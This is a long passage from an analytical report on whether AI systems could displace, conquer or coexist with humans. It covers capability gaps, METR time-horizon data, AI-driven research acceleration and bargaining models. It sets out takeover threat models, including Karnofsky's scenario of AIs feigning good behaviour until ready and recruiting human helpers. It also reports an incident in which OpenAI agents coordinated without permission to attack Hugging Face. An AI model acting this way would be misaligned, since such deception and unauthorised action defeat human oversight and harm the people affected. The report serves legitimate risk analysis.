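Counting species is therefore misleading. Humans have never bothered an enormous number of marine species, mainly because humans don't live in the sea. The balance is very different on land, where people want much of the same space as other large animals. By one widely cited estimate, wild mammals make up only about 4% of the weight of all mammals, and humans and their livestock make up the rest.

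Being useful protects a population, but that protection can end. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960 because tractors and cars took over their work. Farmers mostly just stopped breeding them.

A stronger group could displace a weaker one without either side wanting a conflict, by using more of what both need. A more general version of the argument is that a wider capability gap gives us no reason to expect worse outcomes, because greater capability makes it easier to destroy another group but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it. This would be reasonable if the stronger group's needs stayed the same. In the Lotka–Volterra model, though, a tenfold rise in the stronger group's carrying capacity is harmless to the weaker group only if the overlap between their needs falls about tenfold as well. That could happen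 if the stronger group moved on to resources that nobody else could use.

### Whether displacement is the default

The Neanderthals came up in a discussion of AI takeover below Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Matthew Barnett, who had also criticised Kokotajlo's essay on the conquistadors, argued that war is costly and risky, so even AIs with different values from ours would often do better by trading and obeying the law. Erich Grunewald replied that violence had been costly for modern humans too, that they could have traded with Neanderthals, and that no single human had been in control of all the others. The Neanderthals had died out anyway. (He added that AIs could likewise compete with people for land and energy.)

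Barnett accepted that when two populations live side by side, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence. But he rejected the claim that this is the default outcome, with the more intelligent population generally developing goals that lead to the other's extinction unless it shares the other's values. He also doubted that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

One extinction can't show that displacement is the usual outcome, and adding other kinds of human doesn't help much. Denisovans in Asia and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* in Indonesia also disappeared after modern humans left Africa, but the dates are uncertain, and in each case the surviving species was ours. The first farmers of central Europe lived near hunter-gatherers for many centuries, so replacement can at least be very slow.

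But the claim Barnett rejects is about the stronger population's goals, and competitive exclusion doesn't depend on goals. Modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals without intending to, just by hunting the same animals and raising more children. By default, the equations predict extinction if the overlap is high and the difference in carrying capacity is large, and coexistence if the overlap is low.

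## Whether a gap large enough for conquest will open between humans and AI

AI systems could displace people by outcompeting them, without trying to defeat anyone. To conquer people, an AI or group of AIs would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it take control of the world against all opposition.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to gain a large enough advantage to overpower every other state and company. The second expects the superintelligence to escape its builders' control and hold that advantage itself. The third expects AI to take over much of the work people do without enabling anyone to overpower everyone else.

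Overcoming all opposition is much harder than beating one opponent. Suppose one side is three times as strong as each of five rivals. Under the ratio form of the contest success function with *m* = 3, the stronger side beats any single rival 96% of the time, but wins only 18% of the time if all five fight together.

The side with the lead in intelligence also has to survive retaliation, since a nuclear-armed state can do enormous damage while losing. Amadori and colleagues list technologies that might prevent that damage, including better missile defences and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to strike back. A lead in intelligence therefore isn't a decisive strategic advantage until it has produced technologies like these.

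### Four sources of AI power

AIs could become more powerful than people by thinking better, thinking faster, running more copies or controlling more of the physical world.

A thousand copies of an AI working at human speed do a thousand years of work in a year, and so do a hundred copies working at ten times human speed. But if a project would take a person ten years and its steps must be done in order, only the faster copies can finish it in one. An AI that thinks better than people can find plans that no number of ordinary planners would find.

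Control of physical means limits how much the other three can help. Suppose building and testing take up a fifth of the time needed to develop a new weapon, and AI can't speed them up. If everything else goes 100 times faster, the whole project goes only 4.8 times faster, and speeding up the rest even more can never make it more than five times faster. This limit matters least for attacks on software, which need almost no building, and most for anything that needs new factories.

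### Winning by numbers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. His Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes that AIs can do anything a person working remotely could do and that they coordinate against humans.

Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trained the first one could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each.

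People could try to unplug the AIs, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they are ready, and to recruit human allies who would rent property and servers for them. He compares the AIs to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The calculations used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year.

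No training run has come close to 10³⁰. Public estimates put the largest runs up to 2025 at around 5 × 10²⁶. By the same method, that would be enough to run only about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of one very large company.

But one training run uses only a small part of the world's computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that by about the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 15 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so at Karnofsky's rate one H100 could run ten copies. The table shows how many copies the world's AI chips could run at different rates.

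| Calculations per second for one copy | Copies with every chip at full speed | Copies with every chip at a third of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1.5 billion | 500 million |
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky's figure) | 150 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 15 million | 5 million |

Nobody knows which row is right. The report Karnofsky drew on has a central estimate ten times his figure, which supports the bottom row. The top row is about what a model needs to write 50 words a second if it uses 100 billion parameters for each word.

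So the world may already have enough chips to run an AI population of the size Karnofsky described, about ten years before the date he assumed. But rival companies and governments own those chips and use them for other things. No current model can do everything a remote worker can, so copies of today's models would be less capable than the ones he described.

At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) already work more hours than people. They now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as before, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

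### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives these time horizons for software tasks.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
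|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and failed too few tasks to show where its limit was. The test in METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those.

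A tenfold rise on this scale is harder to achieve at some points than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a model's chance of success hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On this analysis, the tenfold rise from GPT-4 to o1 was less impressive than it looks, and the later rise to several hours was a bigger achievement.

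Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has corresponded to about five points on this index. These figures imply that the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the four months that METR's own chart showed. The agreement is less reassuring because the index and METR's chart both rely on tasks that a computer can mark.

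METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly check an answer.

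### Tests and real work

AI does much worse on real jobs than these tests suggest. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Using internal data from Google and OpenAI, Naam found that the companies' models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores were 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI. METR had expected some difference, because an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times faster than the people it timed, but that doesn't explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

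Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists some ways METR's original tasks differed from real ones. A computer could score them all, and none involved other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource or penalized mistakes. Those differences matter even more for conquest, since a war has an opponent who reacts, supplies that run out and mistakes that can't be undone.

The success of OpenAI's agents depends heavily on the type of work.

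| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

But agents are improving quickly at longer tasks. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Naam finds that task length grows much more slowly at 80% success, so agents seem to be learning to attempt harder work faster than they are becoming reliable.

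Reliability should matter more in a takeover than in research, because a researcher whose experiment fails can try again, while a failed takeover would alert everyone. If a plan has ten steps and each works 46% of the time, the whole plan works about once in 2,400 attempts. If each step works 95% of the time, the plan works 60% of the time. The need for reliability protects humans less if the AIs can hide their failures or fix them along the way.

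AI is already ahead of humans in some fields. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the best models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and remarkably good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. An Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight technology companies have called for a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

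AI's lead over humans is uneven, as Europe's lead was in 1550. An AI that is superhuman at mathematics and poor at judgement may be able to break into a power company's computers but unable to work out what to do next.

### Chips, electricity and hands

AIs depend on people for nearly everything physical. People run the power stations and repair the cables. The most advanced chips come mostly from a few factories in Taiwan, and only one company, in the Netherlands, can make the key machines those factories use. A model can design a drug or a pathogen, but a laboratory still has to produce and test it, and robots can do only a small part of this work.

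In this report's terms, the AI side's independence is close to zero. If everyone stopped working tomorrow, electricity grids would begin to fail within days or weeks, and the AIs would stop running. Even if the power stayed on, a tenth of the working chips might break down each year, and if nobody replaced them, only 35% would still work after ten years.

AIs' dependence on human labor protects people better against removal than against conquest. AIs that took control early would need people to keep working, much as the British needed Indian farmers, but they could get that work through pay or threats. A gap wide enough for subjugation could therefore open well before AIs could displace people without losing labor they need. The protection against removal would weaken as robots took over the work.

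### How AI research could speed itself up

The gap could widen quickly if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains this loop, which is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). If a company hands much of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still.

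Progress may not keep accelerating, because discoveries get harder to make. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each time their capability doubles, they do twice as much research per month. The next doubling then comes sooner than the last only if it takes less than twice as much research.

- If it takes 1.6 times as much, each doubling takes 1.6/2, or 80%, of the time the previous one took. When the first takes 12 months, the fifth takes about 5.
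- If it takes 2.5 times as much, each doubling takes 25% longer than the one before, and the fifth takes about 29 months.

The loop in which AI helps improve AI is self-sustaining only if each doubling of capability takes less than twice the research of the last. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. People still do part of the research, so doubling AI's capability doesn't yet double the research done.

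The most detailed outside evidence on the loop comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes their finding that it had made as much progress on tests in one year as in the previous two.

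METR thinks Anthropic could be progressing anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the 80% estimate is right and the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also says the test scores could exaggerate the improvement and progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

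The result also depends on how METR analyses the test scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The 1.4 figure matters for the gap between AI and humans because a company can improve unusually fast just by catching up with its rivals.

Anthropic staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a company where everyone works 12 times faster but progress only doubles must have other bottlenecks, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

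Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, and he acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it relies on them for access, and one of the report's contributors received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

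OpenAI published more data and found a much smaller change. Its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of Epoch's index, about 17% faster than Epoch's figure of 14. Its researchers said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models, although some had developed ideas with an agent. One researcher thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and that people often have to correct work that looks finished.

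As another explanation for Anthropic's numbers, Naam cites a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but other inputs, such as staff, data and computing power for experiments, could still have done so.

The evidence so far suggests that AI is speeding up AI research modestly, perhaps more at Anthropic than elsewhere. It doesn't show that each speedup will lead to another, because a company can double its pace once by adopting better tools and then stay at the new pace. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

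Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, by which point it planned to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In August it said its models had not reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

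### Forecasts

METR's report changed some forecasts. Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and was lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects AIs from such a feedback loop to develop new weapons quickly and overpower humanity easily. Christiano sees a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government.

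Those forecasts are at the early end. Mother Jones reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. The people who make the most alarming forecasts also form a small circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

Some earlier forecasts were too low and others too high. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI 2027* predicted that AIs would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and Naam calculates that this overestimates real research work by more than a hundredfold.

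How much that error matters depends on the rate of progress. A hundredfold difference is between six and seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, AI would close it in a little over two years, so a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 100 would be off by only about two years. If reliable performance on real work doubles once a year, closing the difference would take almost seven years. The disagreement is therefore less about what AI can do today than about whether it will improve as fast at real work as it does on tests.

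The early forecasts also assume that developers will keep getting enough money and chips. Developers have increased their spending enormously in the past few years, and critics point out that these increases may not continue. Automated research could make up for slower growth in spending only if it needs fewer experiments, since experiments use the same scarce chips.

None of these dates is a forecast of conquest, because even an AI that did all its own research would have to turn its lead into control of weapons, territory or people.

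### Whether capability brings power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that capability is different from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are far more powerful than people 10,000 years ago, although their brains are much the same, because they have better technology and institutions. AI is another technology that can make people more powerful, so the comparison should be between AIs and people who also have AI.

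Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Hospitals, banks and armies have good reasons to be slow to adopt a system that sometimes fails. While AI spreads, people can restrict what AI systems have access to, monitor them and keep control of important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that in many tasks, such as predicting elections, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit, so AI has little room to do much better.

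The European conquests support part of this, because disease or distance often kept Europeans from using their lead. But the conquerors also gained power by recruiting local people, and Kokotajlo argues that an AI could do the same.

The slow spread of technology is weaker protection against a feedback loop inside a few companies, because those companies can adopt AI quickly. Median daily use of agents by OpenAI's researchers rose by 62% between September and October 2026. An AI could become very capable inside such a company while most hospitals were still testing an older one. It would still need a way to act outside the company, and slow adoption and restricted access would make that harder.

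The claim that people using AI will keep pace holds only while people add something. Today they do, because AI lacks judgement. Suppose that changes, and checking by people takes up a tenth of the time on each project. A team of people and AIs can then never work more than ten times as fast as before, while AIs on their own have no such limit. People could remove it by checking less, but they would then have to trust AIs that they could no longer supervise. (Goldstein's worry about rapid shifts in power is greatest in this situation.)

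Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer to look at market data, while those who expect far more from it listen to people who work in the industry. Market data should be good evidence of AI's effect on the economy, but they would be a poor warning of a capability gap that opened inside a company, because a model that nobody outside the company can use has no sales.

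### Whether AIs would fight on one side

Several companies in the United States and China develop leading AI models, each for its own purposes, although this report has so far treated AIs, like humans, as a single party. Models that anyone can download trail the best by a few months. If one company's AI tried to seize power, the others might help stop it, as the five rivals did in the earlier example.

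How much the followers could help depends on the pace of progress. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a follower four months behind can manage tasks half as long as the leader's. If it doubles every month, the same follower can manage tasks only a sixteenth as long. This is why people who expect one country or company to dominate think a small lead at the start of a feedback loop could become impossible to close. The lead may also be larger than outsiders can see, since METR's assessment covered three Anthropic models that were better than any the public had used.

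Karnofsky argues that if AIs share goals that people don't, and are willing to work together, only their total numbers and resources matter, so he doesn't think rivalry between developers would protect us. Copies of one model are the most likely to cooperate in this way because they have had identical training. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents acted together without permission to attack the AI company Hugging Face. The attack shows that AIs can coordinate, but those agents came from one developer, so it is weak evidence that models from rival companies would join forces against people.

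Even copies of one model can end up working against each other if different people give them different jobs. Human groups have fought each other despite being far more alike than rival AI models are. The Spaniards in Peru, for example, fought a civil war before they had finished conquering the country.

Suppose that AIs together have *k* times the total power of humans, and that a share *a* of that power fights on the human side. The two sides are equal when

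*k*(1 − *a*) = 1 + *ka*, so *a* = (*k* − 1)/(2*k*)

| AIs' total power compared with humans' (*k*) | Share of AI power humans need on their side (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 49.5% |

However wide the gap becomes, humans never need more than half of AI power on their side to match the rest. Conquest by AI therefore requires both a wide gap and most AI power being hostile or neutral. But when *k* is 100, humans contribute only about 2% of their side's strength. They would be far less important to their allies than the Tlaxcalans were to the Spaniards, and would depend just as much on those allies keeping their word after victory.

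## Whether humans could keep their place beside far more capable AI

AIs with far more total power than humanity might still leave people what they have. The AIs might gain from trading with people, fear what people could do to them, or care what happens to people. The most hopeful writers rely on trade, because it could protect people even if AIs didn't care about them.

### Comparative advantage and its exception

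In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if the other work they give up to do it is worth less than what anyone else would have to give up.

In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 an hour as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour and would produce much less at anything else. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but if it sees the patient, it gives up $2,000 of engineering. Together they produce the most, $2,200 an hour, when the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

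This works because computing power is scarce and people can think without it. Smith argues that cheaper chips wouldn't end human work, because AI would make society richer and a richer society would find more valuable uses for the chips.

But a comparative advantage may not pay enough to live on, because nobody will pay a human doctor more than the same care would cost from an AI. In the example, the AI can do an hour of the human's work in a fifth of an hour, time it could otherwise use to produce $400 of engineering. If chips became so plentiful that an hour of their time was worth only $50 elsewhere, replacing the human's hour would cost $10, so the doctor could charge no more than $10 an hour. Smith expects the value of the chips' time to rise instead. He also cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero, once machines can do every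 task.

Smith makes an exception for energy, which people and AI both need. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed city land and people's time, which became more valuable for other purposes. If the owners of AI can turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until most people can't afford fuel or food. Smith notes that markets have had similar effects before, as in late nineteenth-century India, where growing crops for sale seems to have worsened a famine.

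He doubts it will come to that. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, so he thinks energy isn't the main limit on computing power. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. In a preface to the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he argues for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need. Such laws would work only while people control the government and own the AI, and one of his worries is that AIs will demand to own themselves.

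The theory also assumes that the stronger side has to trade for what it wants, so people need some protection from force that trade itself doesn't provide. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that trade need not benefit both sides if one can force the other to work or take its resources. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* reaches a similar conclusion. In its example, a person can make 100 cat videos a day, and an AI could make so many more with the same resources that it would try to seize those resources even if its chance of success were one in 50,000.

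Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, observes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land was. This matches the record in North America, where settlers mostly wanted the land. Comparative advantage explains how to divide work among those who are still there, but not whether keeping them there is worthwhile.

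### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don’t trade with ants*, thinks they are wrong about why we don't, because ants could do a lot that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or staying out of kitchens. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day and could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which should be cheaper than hiring a person.

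We don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AIs can talk to us, so Grace thinks the comparison fails. She concedes that AIs may eventually do everything people can do, whereas humans can't do everything ants can. But that could happen well after AIs become very powerful, and until then people might still be useful in a range of small ways.

Grace adds that even a group with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it. Human groups have often made such deals. Communication can reduce deaths without letting the weaker group keep its land. The last Aboriginal Tasmanians on the main island, for example, agreed to leave it and were totally displaced.

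### What exchange can guarantee

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when trade would leave people better off than they were before AI. He compares a group's no-interaction baseline, which is how well off it would be if it had never met the other group, with its disagreement point, which is how well off it is if bargaining fails. Bargaining guarantees a group only its disagreement point, which can be worse than the baseline. For example, a people who could lose all their land in a war may gladly sign a treaty that takes half of it, even though they would have been better off if the other side had never arrived.

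In his model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. The AI turns each unit it keeps into *k* units of whatever it wants, so *k* is its capability. It reaches full output only if humans get enough to keep supplying labour and running the infrastructure. Without them it produces a fraction θ of that output, where θ measures its independence.

Let *x* be the share of resources that would leave humans exactly as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for humans produces *k*θ without them, and *k*(1 − *x*) if it leaves them that share. It gains from the deal only if

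*k*(1 − *x*) > *k*θ, which means θ < 1 − *x*

The *k* cancels. An AI a million times as capable gets a million times as much out of human help, but it could also produce a million times as much alone. Capability therefore doesn't decide whether exchange can protect people, but independence does. If people need a tenth of all resources, exchange can keep them above their baseline until independence reaches 90%. If they need a third, the limit is 67%. (The limit is lower if keeping human labour and institutions going takes more than *x*.)

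Even if a deal would benefit both sides, they may not reach it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer people only what they would have if bargaining failed, or what it takes to keep them working, whichever is more. Mohseni gives a hypothetical example in which AI's independence and bargaining power grow together and people's baseline need is a third of all resources. Exchange stops keeping people above that baseline when AI's independence reaches only about 34%, half the theoretical limit.

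He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62% of them, some deal would leave both sides above their baselines, but bargaining alone led to such a deal in only 37%. Those shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

Competition can help or hurt people. If several AIs compete for human workers, they bid up the human share, but never beyond 1 − θ, which is all that the workers add. If several human groups can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement point. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control something the AI can't do without, such as the supply of chips. They stay above their baseline until the AI's independence passes 92%. The other 95% would already need a good deal of care from the AI when its independence is 50%. (Most of that difference arises because he also assumes that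 the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.)

People's disagreement point could fall a long way without any fighting if they come to rely on AI. The biophysicist Gregory Stock describes an extreme case in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*. In his scenario, superintelligent AIs spend a century taking over transport, power, farming and teaching, and then switch themselves off. He imagines that 95% of people would be dead within months because hardly anyone would remember how to live without machines.

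Stock doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks that AIs would do best in space and have no reason to compete for a wet planet, and that people are already building chips and power stations for them at little cost. In his story, however, people lose the ability to do without AI during the same century in which robots learn to do everything people do.

### When the stronger partner stops needing the weaker

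Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI's independence from people will rise with its capability. It would if AI learned to do all the work people do and robots took over making chips. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, AI's independence could stay below the limit indefinitely.

His main example of what happens otherwise is the collapse in the number of American horses and mules. He finds the same pattern in cells. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy, but a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do one of their essential jobs.

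Very unequal partnerships do last in nature, but Mohseni argues that in those cases the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls how it reproduces. For example, most mitochondrial genes have moved into the cell's nucleus, and farmers decide which of their animals breed. If people survived beside AI on such terms, they would be the domesticated partner, which is a form of subjugation.

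People differ from horses in that they own property. A horse had to work for its food or depend on someone's affection, but people currently own nearly everything, and someone with land or shares doesn't need a job to eat. What happens to people whose labour is worthless therefore depends on whether their property rights hold.

### Institutions and legal rights

Property rights depend on governments, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that governments may also stop needing people. Mohseni cites a parallel from political science, where states funded mainly by oil rather than by taxes on their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on AI police and soldiers would be in a similar position. The comparison has limits, since people in some oil states are very well off, but they depend on their rulers' choices more than taxpayers elsewhere do.

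The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should worry less about AIs' values than about keeping a body of law that everyone accepts. Humans could then retire and live on income from what they own. This arrangement would work well for people if AIs needed the same law to settle disputes among themselves, because it might be awkward to abolish property for humans alone. Mohseni asks who would enforce that law once people had no leverage. He thinks the enforcer would have to be another AI, whose care for people would then matter, or a constraint built into the AIs, which is a form of alignment.

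Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights. An AI that can't own anything or enforce a contract has little to lose by turning on people. If it could do both, each side could expect to gain from many future deals, and breaking one would put the rest at risk.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that an AI gains 10 a year from trading with people and plans 20 years ahead. Trade is then worth 200 to it, so it won't betray them for a one-off gain of 150. If it comes to need people less and gains only 5 a year, trade is worth 100, and the same betrayal becomes worthwhile.

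Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for a period when AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still gain a lot from cooperation. That period could matter a great deal, because what AIs and people agree to during it may shape what comes after. The proposal doesn't cover the most capable AIs, which Salib and Goldstein admit might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

### The power to do damage

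People without anything to sell might still protect themselves by being able to cause harm. Let *h* be the damage they could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's full output. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them the share *x* only if

*x* < 1 − θ + *h*

A fully independent AI has θ equal to 1, so people need *h* to be greater than *x*. If they need 10% of all resources (*x*) and could destroy 15% of the AI's output (*h*), they can keep their share. But if the AI's output grows tenfold and people can do no more damage than before, *h* falls to 1.5%, and the threat is no longer enough to protect their share.

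Threats also give the AI a motive to get rid of the people who make them. Mohseni points out that an AI held back only by fear would be better off if humans didn't exist, so he doesn't count this as a mutually beneficial partnership. Fear gave the Spartans a similar motive to kill the boldest helots. Mohseni still recommends preserving humans' ability to harm an AI's interests, since that would be the only leverage they had left once AI no longer needed them.

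### How much an AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't hurt it, they stay above their baseline only if it cares about them. Mohseni calls this degree of care "alignment" and measures it on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI with alignment α gives weight α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own goal.

Let *b* be people's payoff before AI, which is 0.632 in the model. Leaving them the share *x* costs the AI *kx* of its own output and preserves a human payoff of *b*. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

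α*b* > (1 − α)*kx*, which means α > *kx*/(*kx* + *b*)

| AI capability (*k*) | Share humans need (*x*) | Minimum alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.14 |

If people always need a tenth of the resources, the minimum rises towards 1 as the AI becomes more capable, because a more capable AI could produce more of what it wants from each unit left to them. These figures are lower limits, and those in the first and third rows would be 0.21 and 0.96 if the AI had all the bargaining power. They also depend on the units the model uses to measure the two payoffs, so only the trend is very informative.

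The trend isn't inevitable. In the last row, capability rises to 100, but the minimum stays where it started because people's needs shrink to a thousandth of all resources.

That could happen if the AI gained 100 times as many resources, perhaps by expanding into space, without getting any more out of each. People's farms and houses would then make up a hundredth of their former share, but the AI would give up exactly as much as before by sparing them. The minimum rises only when the AI finds more valuable uses for the particular things people need. Technology can reduce those needs only so far, since a person needs a continuous supply of about 100 watts of food energy however good the farming is.

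The table also relies on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, under which extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI, relative to their value to people, as its capability grows. Under this premise, 42% of the combinations required alignment of between 0.9 and 0.9999, but when he repeated his calculations without it, none required as much as 0.9.

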